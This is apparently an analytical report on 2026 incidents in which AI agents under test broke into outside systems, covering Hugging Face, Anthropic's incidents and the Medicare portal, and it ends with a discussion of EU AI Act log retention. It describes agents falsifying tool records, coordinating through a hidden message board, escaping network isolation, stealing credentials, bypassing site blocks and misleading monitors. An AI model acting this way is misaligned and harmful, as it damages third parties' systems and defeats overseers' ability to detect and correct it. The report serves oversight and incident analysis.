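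The investigators doubt that any agents falsified their records more subtly. They would expect an agent that progressed from crude tests to hiding all evidence of falsification to have left some attempts of intermediate quality, and they found none. They also saw no messages announcing such a success, though they did not search for these thoroughly. The argument is sensible, but it relies on detected cases to infer what undetected ones are like, and the investigators accept that they can't rule out subtler falsification.

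No agent seems to have changed an entry after the system recorded it. Many agents edited or deleted log files in their own environments, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, which a separate mechanism had produced. Keeping the log out of the agents' reach therefore protected existing entries, but it could not prevent false results from being recorded in new ones. A hash chain would have verified all 96 transcripts, just as one verified the false records that Dai and colleagues made another harness write.

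The agents' reasoning revealed the falsification because they wrote openly about what they were doing. The investigators found no attempts to disguise the reasoning text itself. Anyone who had only the tool calls, or a summary of the reasoning, would have been much less likely to notice the falsification.

### Does OpenAI's account agree?

OpenAI also reports that agents tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but states that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This seems at first to conflict with the 96 transcripts that contain false tool records.

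The two accounts' claims about graders are compatible. OpenAI's ExploitGym grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so a false tool record could not mislead it. The claim about monitors is harder to reconcile, because OpenAI's monitors do examine agents' actions. That claim can be read in at least three ways.

- OpenAI may mean that no agent altered a log after the event. The investigators found the same, but a monitor that read one of the 96 transcripts would still have seen at least one false tool record.
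- Its monitors may read another log, which recorded the true commands and outputs. OpenAI's report does not identify one. The investigators' guess is that a scorer designed to read transcripts would have used the kind they saw.
- OpenAI may not have observed these particular cases, or may not have counted small tests as manipulation. Its statement covers only attempts that it observed.

No outsider has settled the matter. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing its monitors' logs for the moments covered by a few of the 96 transcripts. Until then, the first reading is the safest because both accounts support it, but it gives no assurance that a monitor captures what an agent did.

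### Analysis by an implicated model

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average was two million, the whole set came to roughly two billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents read every transcript 12 times, each time looking for a particular kind of behaviour, and rated what they found from 1 to 5. The investigators then read selected passages themselves. OpenAI provided the computing credits for free. The work used about $400,000 of them, or around $300 per transcript.

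The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always put the important findings first. The investigators had no time to read and use much of the analysis from some searches. They checked what they could and found serious mistakes. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors, and they expect other errors remain.

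The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the code a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the message board, though that approval came from other agents taking part in the attack.

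The investigators never caught GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. The model had knowingly joined other agents in unauthorised work, and reading their transcripts might have made it more inclined to cover for them.

This matters more for findings that something hardly ever happened. A person can check a report that an agent posted stolen credentials by looking up the message, but would have to read everything to be sure that something was rare. Several of the investigation's more reassuring results are of this kind, such as the finding that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from people. So is the less reassuring finding that only three to six agents considered alerting a human and none did. A second model from another company, or a few hundred randomly chosen passages read by people, would have given some idea of how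 much the first model missed.

### Who set the terms

In late July, before the investigation began, METR published its view of what outside investigators need after a serious incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, which is a useful standard for comparison.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators got |
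|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or access to the environments | Nearly complete transcripts for one message board over one week, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None, as training was outside the scope |
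| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, with some writing and revision elsewhere |

OpenAI also chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the package service on 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's word that they were missing no critical steps between that transcript and the replacement. The period excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

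Within those dates, the agreement listed seven questions. They concerned the models involved, their instructions, the main events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators were not to assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents might have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

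OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. It withheld some details of how it trained the main model. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

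Critics objected to calling this an independent investigation. OpenAI had picked the dates and the questions, could strike out passages, and would decide whether to invite the same people back. Some wanted a neutral body, like the one that investigates air crashes in the United States, with full access and control over its own report. They also wanted laws requiring AI companies to submit to its investigations after serious incidents.

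The investigators acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits. They justify accepting the terms by arguing that outsiders are most useful early, while the company is still working out what happened and can still collect data for them. OpenAI gave them more data when they asked, and invited them back twice.

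The results partly support the investigators. Their sampling test exposed the gaps in the first set of transcripts, and they learned that agents had falsified some tool records only on their third visit, when they had the fuller set. A team that arrived months later might have had better terms but less chance to influence which data OpenAI collected. The report describes the investigators' methods and mistakes in enough detail for readers to judge how well they answered their seven questions. The critics' objection is strongest on the subjects those questions did not cover. Readers cannot use the report to judge OpenAI's safeguards, training or response, which may matter more to the public than how the agents organised their message board.

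### How firm the findings are

Some findings are well established, because separate records support them or because anyone with the data could check them directly.

- Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, as The Decoder reports, so this does not depend on OpenAI's transcripts alone.
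- Agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged tens of thousands of messages. The investigators could match nearly all the messages they sampled to the agents that wrote them.
- Some transcripts contain false records of tool calls.

Others are probable.

- About 700 agents took part in the attack. That hundreds did is beyond reasonable doubt, but the exact figure depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol classified their behaviour.
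- The agents were looking mainly for information about the scorer. Their messages and reasoning support this, and they could already calculate the flags. But reasoning text can leave out influences on a model's behaviour, and OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.
- Falsification of transcripts remained small in scale, and agents seldom tried to deceive people. Both conclusions depend on AI analysts that had already missed some of what they were looking for.

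The remaining questions are not answerable from these records.

- Would the agents have attacked Hugging Face if they had known that no scorer would read their transcripts? Answering this would take experiments with the main model.
- What did agents do in the stretches that resets wiped, or after their transcripts broke off? The investigators don't know, for example, how many agents eventually submitted a dishonest answer.
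- Did any agent falsify its records so well that no sign of it remained, or delete messages from the board on 19 July?
- How did training produce this behaviour? OpenAI reports that unauthorised probing of systems became more common during one of the model's training runs, but the investigators had no training data with which to check this.

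## How late do organisations learn what their agents did?

OpenAI had records of the attack on Hugging Face from the day it began, 11 July, but did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were behind it. Separating four moments helps show where such a delay arose: when the agent acts, when the act is recorded, when someone recognises what the record means, and when the people affected are told.

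In a recording failure, nothing recorded what the agent did. In a reading failure, a record exists but nobody examines it. In an escalation failure, someone notices a warning, but it never reaches a person who both understands it and can act on it. In a disclosure failure, the organisation knows what happened but doesn't tell those affected.

| Case | Act | Record | Recognition by the developer | Notice to those affected |
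|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | During the attack, by both companies | 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | During the runs | 24 July | 27 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | During the run | August or early September | By 9 September |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | During the run | By 12 August | 10 September |

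### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Agents had been leaving notes for one another in OpenAI's package service since 12 May, and by 26 May they had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI reports that around that time an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board and also saw forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did with this information.

The date matters because, according to Willison (2026), OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June with access to the same service. The model could therefore learn from the messages already there. Willison's article, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. If OpenAI had closed the message board after the sighting in May, the model would have trained without it, but nobody can say whether it would then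 have behaved better in July.

A port sweep, a systematic search for open connections on other machines, triggered the alert of 27 June. Staff let the run continue even though they had worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. In their defence, ExploitGym tests hacking, so some traffic that looked like an attack was normal, but the destination of this traffic was a warning sign.

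The agents' activity then overloaded the package service, which failed late on 4 July. After an alert the next day, responders found an administrator account that no one at OpenAI had authorised and plug-ins that let agents run commands. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July with a rebuilt service, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again.

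OpenAI's own statement about that week is the best evidence that escalation failed. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it on 27 June. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. There was also a failure to read the models' reasoning, because OpenAI's monitoring of it concentrated on other work.

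Published accounts differ on what happened to the early messages. Willison's timeline says OpenAI deleted them after the outage, while OpenAI's technical report says the company preserved the service's storage. Both can be true if OpenAI removed the messages from the live service but kept a copy. That copy would help anyone check what the responders could have known in June.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert that finally led to recognition of the incident. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents took control of a machine that hosted the package service and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

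### How the two inquiries met

Hugging Face had already found the intrusion by itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says that language models help sort its security alerts, and that a combination of alerts pointed to the break-in. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. That was about 46 hours after their first command on a Hugging Face server. The break-in ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page someone within minutes on any day. This suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

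To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the attack commands in its logs. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. A company that discovers only during an incident that its chosen model refuses such material will lose time when it needs to act quickly.

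*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline. The timeline's count of about 17,600 actions begins on 9 July with the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. Hugging Face took the actions from the logs of a code sandbox the agents had used and matched them with its own platform's logs. The true number may be higher, because the count includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

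Even with this evidence, Hugging Face did not know on 16 July which model had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was at risk.

The companies made the connection through details that both had on record. OpenAI's responders had traced some of the agents' files to an account at an outside storage service. They found Hugging Face credentials among those files and, on 20 July, asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the host name of OpenAI's package service and the same storage account.

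The credentials alone were weak evidence, because two intruders can hold the same credential and some Hugging Face credentials were on public web pages. The host name was much stronger evidence, because it belonged to a service that OpenAI ran internally. The storage account showed that both companies were looking at activity organised from the same place. If Hugging Face already had these details on 17 July, comparing them that day could have connected the inquiries three days earlier.

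OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it recognised the connection and told the public a day later. The delay therefore came mainly from escalation and reading, though almost all the evidence about what happened inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day the reviewers had found six runs in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Four of the runs involved the same organisation, so there were three incidents, the earliest in April. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran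 the test environment, had left a connection open.

Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. One act had been detected at the time. A model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and PyPI's security software removed it after about an hour. By then the package had run on 15 systems. Its removal prevented further harm but did not lead anyone to trace the package to Anthropic's test.

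The main failure was in reviewing the transcripts, which had existed for up to three months. Reviewers found the incidents within a day of starting to look. Anthropic concludes that monitoring the logs in real time, or reviewing transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, would have helped. Someone should also have checked before the tests that the environment was cut off from the internet.

A fourth incident, from January, took longer to find because the July review had left out the transcript that recorded it. To work quickly, Anthropic had used AI agents to search for the runs to review, and they missed a set that also had internet access. The figure of 141,006 runs was therefore incomplete, because it counted only those the search had selected. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting a complete set of transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation.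 Outside investigators' sampling had similarly exposed a gap in OpenAI's first set of records.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

That result is reassuring but hard to turn into a detection rate. A search that finds a share r of such incidents would find all four known ones with probability r⁴. At r = 50%, that probability is about 6%, so four successes cannot rule out a search that misses half of all incidents. The people who designed the search also knew about the four incidents, which makes the test easier.

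Anthropic also tested its new monitors, which read models' reasoning after the event, on the known incidents. They missed the incident involving the PyPI package because the model had written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Other monitors, designed to block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test. It tried a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

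The most detailed chronology comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released on 23 November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises. In Australian time, the act took place early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare, at 2:42 am on 10 September, 83 days after the act. (Some accounts give the American date of the act, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email, which makes 84.)

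Of the 83 days, 54 passed before OpenAI documented the incident and another 29 before the email. The review found the act in records that already existed, so the first delay came from a failure to read them. The 29-day delay in disclosing it is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew by then that its agent had broken into a government system. No public evidence shows who at OpenAI knew during those 29 days, so slow internal escalation may have contributed.

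Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave two explanations to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and accepted that neither was good enough. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He also said staff had treated the incident as a technical matter for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

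Companies have some reason to get the facts right first. Anthropic notified organisations within three days, but its first public account missed an incident and made claims about what the models believed that Anthropic later withdrew as too strong. Still, a warning to an affected organisation does not need to explain the agent's motives. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August which server the agent had entered and how, and sent the rest later. Kwon told the inquiry that the company would now notify others even with partial information.

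OpenAI added to the delay by writing to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email until the agency's daily check of the mailbox the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the impact low. Escalation inside the government was also slow. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email.

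The messages also show that an affected organisation may not want immediate publicity. On 18 September, Services Australia's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The agency was still checking its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI's email described. Private notice lets an organisation start such checks, and the public can be told afterwards.

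The number of Australian websites known to be involved grew as the reviews continued. When the prime minister announced the breach in late September, he named three other sites, and his deputy said the agents' activity there appeared normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that the agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites, some of it non-public.

Kwon also agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, which had enabled it to report a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. That is a large improvement on 83 days, but it is one case, and it is unclear from the hearing coverage whether the 48 hours began with the breach or with its detection.

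### What the known cases leave out

All these cases came to light during the same few weeks of attention. OpenAI's announcement led to Anthropic's review, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often agents break into other organisations' systems, but they show that such break-ins can go unnoticed for months.

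They also provide little evidence about recording failures. Every row in the table has a record made during the act, but that doesn't show that organisations record well, because reviewers who search transcripts can only find acts that left one. If an agent's harness failed to log a run and the affected organisation noticed nothing, the case would not be in the table.

Known delays understate how late organisations learn of incidents, because the slowest cases are still undiscovered. In July the longest known delay at Anthropic was about three months, but discovery of the January incident raised it to at least seven. Reviews also miss anything older than the period they search. OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

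Affected organisations rarely noticed the incidents on their own. Hugging Face did, but its attackers took thousands of actions and gained control of several of its server clusters. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and apparently neither had Services Australia. Four organisations are too few for a reliable rate, but a quiet intrusion by one agent is presumably harder to notice than a noisy one by hundreds of agents.

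Some incidents are known to a developer but not to the public. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, states that OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters made it public. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, far more than have been publicly described in any detail. Anthropic said it found no other cases as serious, which does not rule out milder ones.

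Two independent lists of incidents would allow a rough estimate of how many remain hidden. Suppose a developer's review finds 12 incidents, and affected organisations find 6 without its help, of which 4 are also on the developer's list. The review caught 4 of those 6, so its 12 incidents may be about two-thirds of the total:

N ≈ (12 × 6) ÷ 4 = 18

The two lists contain 14 different incidents, which leaves about four that nobody has found. This estimate is probably too low, because both sides are likely to notice the same conspicuous attacks. In the cases above, Hugging Face is the only affected organisation known to have found an intrusion without the developer's help, so nobody can yet make a useful estimate for 2026.

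Most organisations that use agents could not carry out such a review. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of data. A smaller company would have far less data to examine, but it could examine only what it had kept. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the record of the January incident would have been gone by the time anyone looked for it.

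## Which records must be kept, for how long, and who may see them?

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep some agents' logs for at least six months, although six months would have been too short for Anthropic's January incident. The Act's logging duties do not apply until December 2027. Data protection law already applies to most agents that handle information about people, and it limits how long a company may keep that information.

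### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act's main record-keeping duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on how much it can do without a person. The category covers uses listed in an annex to the Act, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review summarises. It also covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

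| Agent's work | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is a listed use |
| Assesses whether a person can repay a loan | Yes | Credit assessment of individuals is a listed use |
| Pays suppliers' invoices | No | No listed use covers it, whatever the sums |
| Writes software | Normally no | The same reason, unless the agent also does listed work |
| Drafts a hospital's visit notes | Usually no | It would need to count as a medical device that requires outside assessment |

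An agent with a listed use can be exempt from the category if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. An agent that converts job applications into a common format might qualify, but one that profiles the applicants would not. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

A company can also make an agent high-risk by changing its purpose, for example by instructing a general office agent it has bought to rank job applicants. The company may then take on the legal duties of a provider, which are heavier than those of a deployer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original supplier to hand over technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one. Such an exclusion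 in the supplier's terms could leave the company with a provider's duties but little of the evidence it needs to meet them.

The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the kinds of system that an outside assessor is qualified to examine, and being on that list does not make agents high-risk.

### When the duties begin

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the starting date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Many guides still give the old date. EU legislators gave late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities as reasons for changing the Act.

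The delay covers the articles on logging and retention but does not expressly include Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring after sale and serious incidents. On a literal reading, those two have applied since 2 August 2026. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules defining which systems are high-risk are also delayed, so they probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

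The Act covers systems already in use on the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Agents change so often that many will lose this exemption. A company that claims it for an agent will need a change log to show that the agent's design has not changed significantly.

### Logs under Articles 12, 19 and 26

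The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

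If an agent reads 400 job applications and rejects 350, a full trace with versions, inputs, tool calls, results and human decisions would very probably satisfy Article 12. A log with only start times and error codes probably would not, because nobody could tell from it that the agent had started rejecting everyone over 50. But the article does not mention tool calls, delegation or model versions, so a company could argue that it may omit some of them.

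*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs with tool calls and model versions are not enough where people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that people did not really exercise. The argument is convincing as practical advice, since the double payment of invoice 8841 would be hard to explain without a record of the clerk's "Try again". It is less certain as a reading of the law, because Article 12 leaves open which events are relevant.

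Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, according to Baig and Kazmi's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months will sometimes be too short. For example, an applicant may learn only a year later that others with similar qualifications got interviews.

Both duties extend only to logs under the organisation's control. If the hiring agent runs on its provider's servers and the employer can see only the final rankings, the provider has to keep the detailed log. If the employer runs the harness itself, that duty falls mostly on the employer. A contract should specify who keeps which part, because otherwise each side could assume the other has the inputs.

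Deployers must also monitor the system, assign its oversight to competent people with the authority to intervene, and tell workers and their representatives before using it at work. An agent's trace provides little evidence of whether an employer met these duties. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, which decisions that person may take, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

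### The unfinished logging standard

Technical standards are supposed to make Article 12 more specific. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that by June 2026 ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was open for formal comment. StandICT.eu's listing, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, also gives the international standard as a final draft.

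The European standard matters more for compliance. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The international standard supplies much of the technical detail.

An earlier draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), groups the events that should trigger a log entry under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Its headings include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. None refers to tool calls or to one agent handing work to another. According to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

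VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, explains that the draft requires details of failed operations, retries, escalation and recovery. For invoice 8841, that would probably include the timeout, the clerk's intervention and the second attempt. But the draft does not prescribe a fixed format, so two companies could both follow it and still struggle to combine their agents' records.

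### Monitoring after sale and reporting incidents

Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyse data about how its high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. Where relevant, this includes their interaction with other AI systems. Traces could supply much of the data, but the provider also needs a written plan for reading them and customers willing to share their own traces. The Omnibus gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027, three months before the first systems must comply, to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

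Article 73 covers serious incidents, which are deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A hiring agent that unlawfully discriminates could cause a serious incident, but an invoice agent that pays the same invoice twice would not, even if it were high-risk.

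The provider must report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but the limit is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. An intact trace can supply the facts for such a report. It rarely proves the cause by itself, but the provider need not finish its reruns before reporting, because reasonable likelihood is enough.

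The reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that leaves its transcripts unread for three months may still report on time. The articles on monitoring are supposed to prevent this, but they set no deadline for reviewing logs.

A provider must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause. For an agent, such changes could include rewriting its instructions. The safest response is to suspend the agent, save its full configuration and then work on a copy.

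Who receives the report depends on who built the system. Under the Omnibus, most providers that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model report to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. OpenAI would normally report there if it sold a hiring agent based on its own model, but a software company that built one on OpenAI's model would report to a national authority. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, according to its web page *AI Act* (2025), which still gives the old starting date.

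Some guides mix the Article 73 deadlines with others. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. These match the voluntary code of practice for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. That code is more relevant than Article 73 when an agent breaks into another company's systems during a test. Reports under either system go to public authorities, so they would not necessarily alert the company whose systems the agent entered.

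The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, also requires organisations to report personal data breaches, such as the invoice agent emailing the payroll to a supplier. An organisation normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

### Rules for finance and guidance from Singapore

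Some financial firms have had demanding record-keeping rules for decades. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves or their clients, to keep some records for six years and others, including business communications, for three. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years. A firm that keeps them electronically must either use storage that prevents rewriting and erasure or keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion that is complete enough to recreate the original.

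An agent's trace could satisfy that rule if the firm kept its full contents. A hash chain alone would not be enough, because the firm must be able to recreate the original order, and a hash chain only shows whether someone has changed it. Sharif's audit format keeps only hashes of inputs and outputs, so a firm that used it would also need the separate store of raw data. It is less clear whether messages between two of a firm's own agents count as business communications.

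Under the AI Act, financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep their AI logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. They can also meet the duty to monitor a high-risk system by following those governance rules.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to limit what agents can do, make named people accountable, apply technical controls and help users to act responsibly. A trace can show whether an agent stayed within its limits and whether it stopped for approval. A company also needs its inventory and approval records to show who chose those limits.

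### The case for keeping less

An agent's trace can contain a customer's address, details of a job applicant's health or a manager's opinion of a colleague. Under the GDPR, an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. People can also ask the organisation to erase their data, and it must normally answer within a month.

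None of these rules bans audit trails. An organisation can refuse to erase data that it must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. Once the AI Act's duties apply, an employer could cite the six-month minimum if a rejected applicant asked it to delete the hiring agent's log. After six months, the employer would need another reason to keep the log.

The AI Act sets no such minimum for the company with the invoice agent, although tax and accounting law will require it to keep the invoices themselves. The company has to explain why it needs the rest of the trace. The possibility of finding a use for it later is a poor reason. The company has a much better reason to keep payment traces for a year if agents' mistakes have taken up to seven months to discover, especially if it has written that reason down in advance and restricts access.

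Traces also record the staff who work with agents. For invoice 8841, the trace shows that the clerk answered in under four minutes and gave the wrong instruction. That information is essential for explaining the double payment, but a manager could also use traces to rank clerks by response time. Workers may reasonably object to being ranked this way, and in Germany a works council has a legal say over technical systems that can monitor employees' conduct or performance. An organisation can reduce the conflict by banning the use of traces in performance reviews, recording every search of them, and checking those records for breaches of the ban.

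Trade secrets are another reason to restrict access. A trace may reveal a company's prices, a supplier's terms or instructions that took engineers months to write. Model providers likewise withhold most of their models' reasoning from customers. These interests are legitimate, but a company can also cite them to hide an embarrassing failure, and outsiders without access to the record cannot tell whether it is doing so.

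### What each protection costs

Organisations can protect people and secrets without deleting whole traces, though every method removes something that an investigator might need.

| Method | How it works | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Software blanks out names, account numbers and other details | Links between records, if two payments to one supplier both show only a blank |
| Consistent codes | Software replaces each name with the same code every time | Some privacy, because the other details may reveal who "Supplier 212" is |
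| Separate storage | The audit trail holds times, versions and identifiers, and a restricted store holds the contents | The reason for an action, if someone deletes the contents first |
| Access controls | Only certain people can open a record, and the system logs each visit | Speed in an emergency, and independence if the people under investigation grant access |
| Legal hold | The company suspends deletion of records relevant to a dispute or investigation | Privacy, while the hold lasts |

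Redaction software also makes mistakes. It may remove the invoice number because it looks like a telephone number, or miss a customer's name that the agent misspelled. The company should therefore keep the original in a restricted store for a limited time and record which version of the software made the redacted copy.

A hash of personal data isn't necessarily anonymous. A British bank account number has eight digits, so there are only 100 million possibilities. An ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and find the match. A company can prevent this by adding a long random value to each number before hashing it. When it has to erase the data, it destroys the random value too.

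Deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log makes later checks of its hash chain fail. If the chain contains only hashes of encrypted contents, the company can instead erase the contents by destroying the decryption key, which leaves the chain intact. An auditor can then confirm that an entry existed at a given time but cannot read it. The company should log the erasure, the reason for it and who approved it, so that auditors can distinguish it from a cover-up.

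The Omnibus allows the AI Office to order a company under its supervision to retain data and documents that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance, but the order can't recover what the company has already deleted. Companies therefore need a rule that automatically starts a legal hold, which suspends deletion, for example when a severe alert occurs or another organisation reports an intrusion. The hold should name the agents, dates and systems it covers. Someone also has to end it so that the records aren't kept permanently.

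### Retention periods and late discoveries

Model providers set default retention periods to suit their own needs, which include detecting misuse and limiting the customer data they hold. According to its 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep no content. Providers change these terms, and customers' contracts may differ, so a company should check the terms that apply to it and record the date it checked.

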